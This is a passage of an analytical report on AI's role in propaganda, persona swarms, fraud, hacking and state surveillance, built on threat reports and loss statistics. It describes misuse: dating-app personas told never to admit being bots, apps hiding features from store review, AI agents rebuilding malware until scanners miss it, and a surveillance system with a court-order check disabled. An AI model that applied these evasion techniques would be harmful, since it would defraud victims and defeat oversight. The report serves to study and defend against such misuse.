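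Alyukov and colleagues explain most of the references to Kremlin-linked sites by data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They think a chatbot cites a Pravda site because it has little else to cite. In *Talking points*, a test of how chatbots surface Russian state media, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these gaps on purpose. Lawfare also attributes some chatbot errors to accident and others to deliberate seeding. Both explanations can be true, since a network that publishes millions of articles will sometimes be the only source on an obscure claim.

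They do imply different limits on the method's reach. If propaganda gets through only where reliable coverage is missing, publishing twice as many articles will not help on subjects that newspapers cover well. The propaganda's reach would depend on how many people ask about subjects that reliable outlets ignore. The audits couldn't measure this, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, even an assistant secretly instructed to raise a subject rarely had an opportunity to do so.

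Neither audit tested whether users believed the false answers. The threat from the Pravda network is plausible for breaking news and obscure claims, where reliable articles may not exist yet, but there is little evidence so far that the network has won a significant audience.

### Swarms of AI personas

A 2026 article in *Science* argues that AI could also change influence operations through swarms, groups of AI agents that each run a persona and coordinate without a person directing every step. The personas join a community, imitate how its members talk and adapt to the replies they get. Because many of them express the same view in different words, members come to think that most people around them hold it. Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* calls this illusion "synthetic consensus" and treats it as the main danger, since people's opinions and sense of what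 is normal can follow what others seem to think.

A swarm would not need a viral post, because the community's members are already an audience. It would need accounts that last and that members accept. The dating apps and the University of Zurich's Reddit accounts showed that AI can do parts of this, but they did not show that fake agreement changes what a community believes.

The best field evidence is in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), published by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. It includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. Cyabra found that simpler fake accounts post on their own pages and talk mainly to one another, so they often don't reach real people. Newer ones use AI to write comments that fit the discussion under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians. Cyabra classed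 as fake 22% of the 3,622 profiles it analysed in the online discussion of the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025.

These accounts reach other people's audiences through comments, as the invented journalists reached readers through newspapers. They need only a small audience of their own, and cheap, fluent comments make the method easier. Cyabra's figures rely on its own classification, and the company sells protection against such accounts. The figures cover where the comments appeared but don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

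Platforms can limit a swarm by deleting its accounts. The NATO centre tests this every year by buying fake engagement and checking how many of the accounts behind it survive. In late 2025, platforms removed an average of 50.4% of them within five weeks, up from 13% in 2024. X removed 82% and TikTok 4%. If those rates continued for 15 weeks, a group of 1,000 accounts would shrink to about 6 on X and 885 on TikTok. The test accounts were crude spam bots, so careful personas would probably last longer.

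The price of fake accounts rose on every platform between 2024 and 2025. We would expect this if cheaper writing had made accounts the bottleneck, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute part of the rise to stronger defences. Accounts were still cheap, so their price alone would not stop a determined operator.

The *Science* article recommends looking for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people, rather than for copied text. The more a swarm's personas agree, the more convincing their false consensus is, but the easier it is to detect. In a large public debate, the platform has plenty of normal behaviour to compare them with, but in a local group of 50 people, a handful of personas could look like a large part of the membership while leaving too few posts for a statistical test.

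## Fraud: documented operations and loss statistics

Fraud that uses invented personas leaves clearer evidence than influence operations that use them. AI companies can often see which tasks a gang gave to a model and which it left to people, and police and consumer agencies total the losses victims report.

### Which jobs went to software

In the dating-app case that Anthropic described in September 2026, software generated most of the messages. The personas sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, with up to 94 for each user. At one message a minute, writing that many would take about 39,000 hours, or two weeks of work for roughly 490 full-time typists. The studio kept paid workers mainly to reassure doubtful users with video calls and follows.

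Software also helped convince users that the personas were real people. The studio instructed the personas never to admit being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video, and to lead each user through fixed stages of conversation. Other programs generated fake likes and profile visitors, played recorded "video" when no worker was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. This automation would have let the studio reserve its paid callers for the users who most needed convincing, though Anthropic does not report whether it did.

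The studio worked hard to stay in the app stores. Part of the apps' interface ran only during Apple's or Google's reviews, and the developers gave the 20-odd versions different internal names so the stores would not connect them. During a review, they could also hide a feature that sent payments to outside processors. Claude helped build the apps, so AI saved labour here too, but the studio still needed the stores to reach people and the processors to collect money.

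Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost. Someone who bought coins to keep chatting with an invented woman may never learn that she wasn't real, so much of this loss is unlikely to appear in crime statistics.

OpenAI divides scams into three stages: the ping (making first contact), the zing (stirring up a strong emotion such as desire or fear) and the sting (taking the money). In February 2026 it described a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia and aimed at Indonesian men, in which people did more of the work as the payment came closer.

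The gang used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "Klub Romantis" and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated replies shared the conversation. The receptionist persona then handed each man to a "mentor", a worker who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The men paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. The gang called the final demand the "kill". In one letter, the gang asked for 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000.

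The gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned and the sum the gang hoped to extract. The workers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Most of the other gangs that OpenAI caught used AI for less. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and finds that most of them added AI to methods they already had. Translation was a common use. One Cambodian operation sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen members discussing trades with an "expert", but the gang had written the whole conversation in Chinese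 and translated it with AI in one go.

| Operation | What AI did | What people did | How it reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps (Anthropic) | Most of the chat, much of the code, portraits | Video calls, follows, some of the chat | App stores |
| Fake dating agency (OpenAI) | First chat, advertisements, translation, status reports | Pressed victims to pay, supervised staff | Paid advertisements |
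| Fake law firms that promised to recover stolen money (OpenAI) | Translation, replies in a lawyer's style, forged membership cards | Dealt with victims and collected fees | Social media posts and advertisements |
| Cambodian investment groups (OpenAI) | Cold messages, fake group discussion | Ran the accounts and groups | Bulk text messages, WhatsApp |
| Nigerian investment fraud (OpenAI) | Advice on advertising to wealthy Latin Americans and hiding the gang's location | Ran the advertisements and the scam | Paid advertisements |

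In each case the gang still had to reach people, and OpenAI judged that the choice of channel mattered a great deal, however much the gang used AI. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, as it did with propaganda, but figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, make it plausible. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), Reuters reported that Meta projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Fraudsters can evidently buy distribution on a large scale. The main limits on their reach are the price and the accounts they lose, whereas a propagandist may have no earnings to pay for distribution.

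OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to run them. This ratio doesn't show who gains more, because one scam account can write to thousands of people, while someone checking a suspicious text protects one person.

### Remote workers and a fake finance chief

North Korea places workers under false names as software developers at foreign companies, and their wages help fund the state. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without its AI model, Claude. It argued that AI had removed a bottleneck for the scheme, the years of training each worker used to need.

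The workers still need someone in the United States, because an American employer usually mails a laptop to an American address. A host there has to receive it, keep it running and let the worker connect remotely. The U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted one host, Christina Chapman, who ran a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona. The scheme placed workers at 309 American companies between 2020 and 2023 and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

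Most of that scheme predates ChatGPT, so North Korea could already fill hundreds of jobs with the workers it had. AI may let it use less-trained people and apply for more jobs, but each additional worker still needs a stolen or borrowed identity and a host willing to risk prison. Loss figures are a poor measure of this kind of fraud because the employer often gets the work it pays for. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports losses of under $13 million from AI-related job fraud and notes that the usual aim seems to be access to company networks.

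Thieves who stole from Arup, a British engineering firm, used AI to impersonate people the victim already trusted. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing until a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee then sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers.

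The police believed that the thieves had prepared the videos beforehand and barely interacted with the employee during the call. The dating studio had to pay for live callers because its users would ask questions, but an employee taking orders from a boss may not ask any. The thieves also had bank accounts that could receive an average of $5 million each. In the early mule research, a typical American mule moved slightly under $10,000, so these accounts were probably harder to obtain than the videos.

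Thefts like Arup's seem to be rare, or victims rarely recognise them. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, cost American victims about $3.05 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. Victims linked $30 million of that, about 1%, to AI. One theft as large as Arup's would have made up about 85% of that $30 million.

### Whether the compounds need fewer people

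In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported that the industry was spreading within South-East Asia and to other continents, even as police raided its sites and gangs adopted AI. This growth suggests that AI was not replacing scam workers.

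Other evidence also suggests that scam operations still rely on human labour. The FBI still attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest type of fraud it recorded in 2025, largely to South-East Asian gangs that use trafficked people as forced labour. The Myanmar centre that OpenAI caught used ChatGPT to manage workers who lived on site, drawing up schedules and allocating desks and dormitory places.

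This evidence doesn't rule out AI replacing some workers. An industry can grow while each site needs fewer workers per victim, and these sources don't track that ratio over time. The gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, but that comparison changes as the price of models falls.

AI could also increase the demand for forced labour for a time. A gang that targeted Americans used to need workers who could write English. With a translation tool it can use almost anyone who can type, and one worker told Gressel and colleagues that he spoke no English. Traffickers then have a larger pool of people to exploit, and each captive can handle more conversations, so the gang would gain from holding more people until another step became the limit. If trafficking for typing work fell while recruitment of closers and launderers held steady, that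 would be good evidence that software had taken over the chat.

### Getting the money out

A fraudster who persuades a victim to pay in cryptocurrency avoids the problem that held back the password thieves, because no bank can reverse the payment. The FBI's figures show how much this matters for each kind of fraud:

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported loss | Share that involved cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
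| Investment | $8.65 billion | 84% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | 57% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | 42% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | 35% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 3% |

AI makes long conversations with victims easier to carry on, and those conversations occur mostly in investment and romance scams, where cryptocurrency is common. AI's help with conversation is therefore likely to increase theft more in those scams than in fraud that depends on bank accounts. Criminals behind business email compromise still need accounts that can receive large transfers, and a model that writes better emails doesn't supply them.

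Some scams need a courier to collect from the victim in person. About 725 people told the FBI that couriers had collected gold or cash from them, and they lost $312 million, or about $430,000 each. Software can make the phone call, but a person still has to collect the money or gold and might be arrested. Cryptocurrency kiosks in shops remove the need for a courier because victims deposit the cash themselves. Reported losses through kiosks rose 58% to $389 million.

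Scam gangs still have to turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend without being traced. Much of this business ran through Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace where sellers offered scammers laundering, stolen data and other services. In May 2025 the U.S. Treasury proposed cutting off Huione Group, the Cambodian company behind the marketplace, from the American financial system, saying the group had laundered at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds since August 2021. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels the same month. According to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, rival Telegram markets, especially Tudou Guarantee, took over much of the trade within weeks.

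In October 2025 American prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin linked to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom they accused of running forced-labour scam compounds.

Despite these actions, reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud grew 25% in 2025, to $7.2 billion. That figure includes the months before Huione Guarantee closed, so it cannot show whether losses would have grown faster otherwise. But the quick move to other markets suggests that laundering services were easy to replace, much as most spam shops found another bank after the card networks acted against them. If cheaper conversation had made cash-out the bottleneck, launderers should also have been able to charge more, so their fees would be a better test than total losses.

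The FBI also tries to reach victims of these investment scams before they send more money, through a programme called Operation Level Up. It estimates that the programme has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, which is under 4% of the cryptocurrency investment losses reported in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### The totals and what they leave out

The best-known American fraud totals come from complaints to the FBI and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The same victim can appear in both, so adding them could count some losses twice. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts cases that banks have confirmed.

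| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| FTC | $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $15.9 billion |
| UK Finance | £1.17 billion | £1.17 billion | £629 million in the first half |

The American fraud loss totals rose by between 25% and 33% a year, while the British total hardly changed in 2024 and rose about 3% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier.

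Complaints cover only part of the loss. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,173 adults. Six percent said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, which implies about 15.1 million victims and at least $68 billion in losses. Most victims told someone, usually their bank, but only 13% told the FTC or federal law enforcement. Yet the FTC's loss total is nearly a quarter of Gallup's, so people who lost large sums were probably more likely to report them. The two totals also cover somewhat different scams.

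A few very large losses have a strong effect on Gallup's estimate, since half the victims lost $500 or less but the average was about $5,600. Respondents also described only their household's costliest scam, which lowers the total. A separate poll in February 2026 gives some support to the scale. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that about three in ten Americans had at some time lost money or personal information to a scam, and 24% told Gallup that they had lost money to one as adults.

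Security companies publish higher numbers. F-Secure, which sells scam protection, estimates that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams in a year, according to TechRadar. But F-Secure found that only 52% of victims lost money. If that share holds for the United States, about 21 million Americans lost money, which is much closer to Gallup's 15 million. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) cites loss estimates above $500 billion a year, more than 30 times the reported total. Estimates that far above what victims describe have to rest on strong assumptions about unreported losses, so they are of little use for detecting a trend.

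### The FBI's count of AI-related losses

In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It recorded 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams in which a caller poses as a relative in distress, which news stories about voice cloning often feature, account for just over $5 million.

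The FBI's count covers schemes whose complaints referred to AI, according to PPC Land. A victim who recognised a deepfake might mention it, but victims can't see most of the uses that OpenAI found. An Indonesian man arguing with his "mentor" about a hotel deposit had no way of knowing that ChatGPT was translating the replies. Nor could the Americans in the WhatsApp groups tell that software had translated the other members' enthusiastic messages. The count therefore misses AI use that victims didn't notice, and may also miss losses from schemes that used AI only for office work.

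The count of AI-related fraud can also be too high. Some fake investment schemes advertise AI trading software that doesn't exist, so victims who describe the offer will mention AI even if the criminals never used any. Other victims may blame AI because it is easier to accept being fooled by a machine than by a person.

The FBI's report compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that victims lost to all investment scams, and takes the gap as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The gap doesn't prove this, because it would be the same if most of those scams had used little or no AI. Gressel and colleagues' interviews are better evidence that the count is too low, because every insider they spoke to from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT daily.

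Even a perfect count of AI-related losses from complaint forms would not measure how much AI added to those losses. A scam worker who uses ChatGPT to polish a message might have persuaded the same person without it, but the whole loss would still count as AI-related.

People who mentioned AI in their complaints lost about $40,000 on average, compared with $21,000 across all complaints. Much of the difference is because so many of the complaints mentioning AI concern investment scams, where losses are large. Within investment scams, the averages were proportionally closer, at about $145,000 and $118,500. AI may have helped criminals take more from each victim, but people who lose a lot may also describe the scam in more detail and so be more likely to mention AI.

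### What rising losses can show about AI

The large American losses of recent years continue a rise that began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57% a year, and then grew by an average of 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The pandemic probably inflated the earlier rate by moving more of life online, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI had no effect.

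Most of the increase in total losses since 2020 comes from larger losses per complaint. The number of complaints rose by 27% by 2025, while the average loss almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. This is consistent with the spread of investment scams paid in cryptocurrency, which take victims' life savings rather than the fees that older scams took.

If AI had removed a labour shortage, frauds that depend on long conversations should have grown faster than frauds that need little or none. The FBI breaks its figures down by year and crime type for people aged 60 and over, which allows a rough test:

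| Type of fraud, victims aged 60 and over | Conversation needed | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Often weeks | $1,834 million | $3,519 million | +92% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | Often weeks | $389 million | $584 million | +50% |
| Government impersonation | Usually a call | $208 million | $413 million | +99% |
| Technical support | Usually a call | $982 million | $1,041 million | +6% |
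| Goods not delivered or not paid for | Little | $77 million | $127 million | +65% |
| Credit card and cheque fraud | Usually none | $34 million | $72 million | +113% |

The pattern does not match the prediction. Card and cheque fraud, which usually involves no conversation, grew fastest, and romance scams grew more slowly than disputes over undelivered goods. Something that affects all kinds of fraud, such as more older people reporting, probably explains part of the rise. The tables by age also leave out people who did not give their age, so losses among the over-60s would appear to grow if more of them gave it. The test is also crude, because gangs use AI for forged documents and fake shops as well as conversation.

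Herley's model also predicts that when pursuing a target takes less effort, fraudsters will go after less promising people, so the number of victims should rise faster than total losses. This happened in cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, when complaints from people of all ages rose 48% and losses rose 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. This is the best sign in the FBI's data that easier conversation with targets is affecting fraud, but better reporting of small losses would produce the same result. Older people's average loss to investment fraud of all kinds, however, rose by 7%.

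The FTC received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but 38% of the people who filed them said they had lost money, up from 27%. More convincing scams could explain the rise, as could fewer people reporting scams that failed.

| Explanation | Expected trend | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| AI removed a labour shortage | Fastest growth in frauds with long conversations; more victims with smaller average losses | Mixed: growth across all kinds, but a falling average loss in cryptocurrency investment fraud |
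| AI removed a language barrier | Fastest growth where few fraudsters spoke the language, little change in English-speaking countries | Untested: American losses rose by a quarter in 2025, but none of these totals compares languages |
| AI moved the limit to cash-out | Attempts grow faster than losses; laundering gets more expensive; closing laundering services cuts losses | Losses kept rising in 2025 despite the closures |
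| Other causes, such as cryptocurrency payments and more reporting | Growth that began before 2022 and extends to frauds that need little AI | Fits well, but does not exclude a contribution from AI |

KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports a 38% rise in romance-scam losses alongside Anthropic's account of the dating apps. But the apps' users were buying coins in what looked like an ordinary dating service, so few are likely to have reported a romance scam. The rise could have happened without such apps.

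Fraudsters can aim the same models at Britons as at Americans because both speak English. Yet British losses stayed almost flat through 2024, which suggests that cheaper, better conversation in English is not enough to raise losses by a quarter each year and that local conditions matter a great deal. The British figures are not fully comparable, since they may miss money that victims first moved into their own cryptocurrency accounts. British banks check whether the name on a transfer matches the receiving account. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer within the country, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments.

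## Hacking and state surveillance: harms made mostly of desk work

Hacking and state surveillance are mostly desk work: people look for a way in, write software and sort what they collect. Propaganda needs an audience and fraud needs a victim's trust, but a hacker can break into a badly protected server without either, and a government that reads its citizens' messages prefers to go unnoticed. If shortages of labour and skill limit any harm, they should limit these two.

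### Small groups of hackers with AI agents

According to Anthropic, hacking used to be limited by the supply of working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and by the supply of people skilled enough to use them. Anthropic's September 2026 cases suggest that AI has eased both constraints.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, tracking 42 organisations and breaking into at least 14. AI agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings, and Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The stolen data included party donor and member records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacktivist then combined this data with older leaks in a search engine that let anyone search by name for people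 linked to the targeted movement.

Nobody knows how many organisations the hacktivist would have entered without AI, so the one-in-three success rate doesn't show how much AI helped. The hacktivist also chose which organisations to track, so the rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable organisations are in general. The case is still good evidence about labour, because one person did the hacking, built the search engine and published the results. A hacktivist who wants exposure also doesn't need to cash out, a step that limits many fraudsters.

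Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, worked at similar speed. One went from a single stolen developer login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider, took the data of roughly 200 of its customers, and in a separate theft collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, or about one a minute. AI agents did nearly all of that work. A third downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for login keys that developers left inside. Checking them by hand at a minute each would take one person about 15 working years, but the search used an ordinary scanning program that doesn't need AI.

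AI also weakened one of the main ways defenders make more work for attackers. When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to write another. A group of Russian-speaking spies that targeted more than 20 organisations had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools and rebuild the tools until no product did.

Not all of these people were beginners. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes one Chinese operation as two undergraduates running an automated exploit factory. According to Anthropic, the operation had several operators, two of whom were undergraduates, and one of those two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their system found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, which would be a lot for a small team,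 but the students already knew what to ask it for.

### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic employees, gives a broader picture than the company's hand-picked September cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The employees summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

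| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising malicious code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used the model as they might use a hired programmer, to build tools before an attack. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered, where attackers have to react to whatever they find. The low number could mean that this step still needs a skilled person, or that some of the accounts never got into a network and others used different software once inside.

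Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that added up points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their sample also favors people who do more with a model, because it includes only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and heavier use leaves more detail. The score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks worked, so the rise isn't evidence that more attacks succeeded.

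The 54 accounts that used AI inside networks had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues treat such use as the strongest marker of a dangerous attacker, but their scoring gives it extra weight, which accounts for part of the link. Their more useful finding is that a person's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, as we would expect if the model supplies much of the skill.

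The two sets of evidence are reasonably consistent. By March 2026, AI agents that carried out whole attacks existed but were unusual. Most of Anthropic's September cases involved them, partly because the company picked striking cases and partly because the technique was spreading. Anyone can now download software that sets up such agents, and several groups in the September report used it.

### Lower costs and the same payoffs

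As Anthropic observed, AI lowers the cost of an attack but barely changes the payoff, and people still choose the targets and collect the money. The break-even rule from the flat scam shows why the lower cost still matters. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled hacker 40 hours at $50 an hour and succeeds one time in five. It pays only if the stolen data is worth more than $10,000. If AI agents cut the hacker's time to four hours, the threshold drops to $1,000, plus the cost of computing. A company whose data is worth $5,000 was not worth attacking before, but now it is. Anthropic expects this to happen, as Brundage and colleagues did in 2018.

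Some hackers steal the keys that let a company's software use an AI model, and the company gets the bill for their computing. The hacktivist worked this way for a month, and the stolen keys also made the traffic appear to come from the keys' owners. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Access to the best models has become a scarce input, though stolen keys for ordinary models seem plentiful.

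Making data easier to steal doesn't make victims more willing to pay. The same criminal demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, but that doesn't show the victim paid. If more gangs steal similar data, its price on criminal markets should also fall. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it was extorting, through the official programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws.

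Spies and hacktivists don't need the victim to pay, because they want the data itself. Their limit was that somebody had to read it all, and AI now helps with that. The Russian-speaking spies had it extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. So AI is likely to add more to espionage and political leaks than to extortion, where the victim still decides whether to pay.

### Other companies' evidence

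Google sees attackers when they use its Gemini models and through Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first case in which the company believes criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which people rarely write into an exploit. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the flaw. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so the attackers still needed a valid password for each victim.

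Google's later reports describe more automation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports an attack in which AI agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of logins, all in less than six hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the same September research, and its headline matches Anthropic's judgement that AI has narrowed the gap between states and small groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one system attacked software flaws without any human input. The software's makers had already published fixes for those flaws.

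Microsoft's annual report, based on data from the computers it protects, finds that AI has cut the time attackers need to find logins, spread through a network and remove data from days to minutes (summarised in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). In a year, break-ins through flaws in public-facing software rose from 15% of incidents to 24%, and those that began with phishing rose from 7% to 23%. Microsoft thinks AI probably caused part of both increases. These figures are shares of incidents, so they don't show whether the number of incidents rose.

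Microsoft and Anthropic both found that the methods were familiar. Microsoft's testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, said that most of the weaknesses they exploit in how organisations handle logins have nothing to do with AI, and exist because too many accounts have too much access. This suggests that simple methods would have worked on most organisations all along, and that they were protected because nobody had time to try everyone, not because attacks required rare skill. So far, AI seems to have contributed mainly labour and ordinary competence, while its help in finding unknown flaws has been smaller and more recent.

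AI may come to supply expert skill too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that leading models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that normally require ten years of experience. Models have improved a good deal since. But the institute's tasks are exercises, and a real company may have staff monitoring its network who would notice an intruder.

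### Whether defenders' AI makes up for it

Defenders also do desk work, and the same models can help them. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find software flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Microsoft (2026) writes that the tools that speed up attackers can let defenders work continuously and at the same speed, but concludes that attackers have benefited first. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that warning, since it sells security products and urges its readers to invest in AI-based defence.

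Finding a flaw is only part of a defender's job. After a software maker publishes a fix, every customer has to install it, and many wait because an update can break something else. A customer is exposed for roughly the time it takes to install the fix minus the time attackers need to build an attack:

days exposed = days to install the fix − days to build an attack

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install fixes and attackers used to need 14 days to build an attack, so the company was exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, and the company would have to install its fixes within 17 days to be as safe as before. Using AI to find flaws faster doesn't help the company install fixes sooner, and may make that harder by adding more of them.

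So defenders' AI probably does most for firms like Google, which write their own code and can update it themselves, and much less for a small charity or local party office that depends on an outside supplier. Nobody knows whether it offsets the attackers' gains overall, because nobody has compared the number of successful break-ins with what it would have been without AI on either side. There is strong evidence that AI has made labour less of a limit on hacking, but only weak evidence on how much extra damage has followed.

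### The price of watching someone

Privacy used to depend partly on the cost of paying people to watch. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), by the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani, put figures on this cost. The paper followed a U.S. Supreme Court ruling in a case where police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device.

Following someone covertly by car took five agents and cost about $275 an hour. A GPS device cost about $10 an hour if police used it for a day and about 36 cents an hour over 28 days. No police force could follow everyone at $275 an hour, so ordinary people could assume that nobody was following them. Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb for courts, that a new technique violates a previously reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper.

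East Germany kept its people under surveillance even though this took a great deal of labor. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 people, and well over 150,000 informants.

By the 2010s, phones and social media had made it easy to collect information about people, but somebody still had to listen to the calls and read the posts. A state that wanted an analyst to spend ten minutes a month on each of 25 million phone numbers would need about 4.2 million hours of work a month, or 26,000 full-time analysts. A language model that can summarise a person's calls and messages removes most of that labour. This matters more for mass surveillance than for spying on one dissident, whom a state always had enough staff to watch.

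### Surveillance with fewer staff

An independent consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build an interception system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic calls Claude the project's main engineering workforce. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and looks for signs of secret meetings. It can also write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the check for one switched off in the part of the system that writes dossiers.

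One person therefore did engineering that a government would normally buy from a specialised company or assign to a team. The system runs on the agency's own machines with its own language model, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the development work but not the system.

The second case is about analysts. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit responsible for religious affairs once had many teams and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Their subjects include Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and the Falun Gong movement. Each dossier follows a template with a space for possible leverage over the person.

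Anthropic gives no staffing figures for the unit before or after, and its detailed account describes one operator running four streams of work that would otherwise take a team. The reduction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the summary suggests. A dossier assembled from public websites may also contain little that the security services didn't already know.

In the third case, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghurs serving in the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operator fed Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and Claude picked out people who had money troubles, were apart from their families or had lost their convictions. Claude then wrote approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and,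 in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked that the messages sounded right. The operator offered payment for information.

Here AI removed the language barrier almost completely, as it did in the scam compounds. Anthropic describes only attempts, so the case doesn't show that the people approached trusted a stranger who wrote the dialect well. Getting a soldier's friend to inform on an armed unit takes more trust than getting a volunteer to install an app.

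### What the watchers still needed

Each of these operations needed something that only a state, or someone working with one, could supply. The table adds two more of Anthropic's cases.

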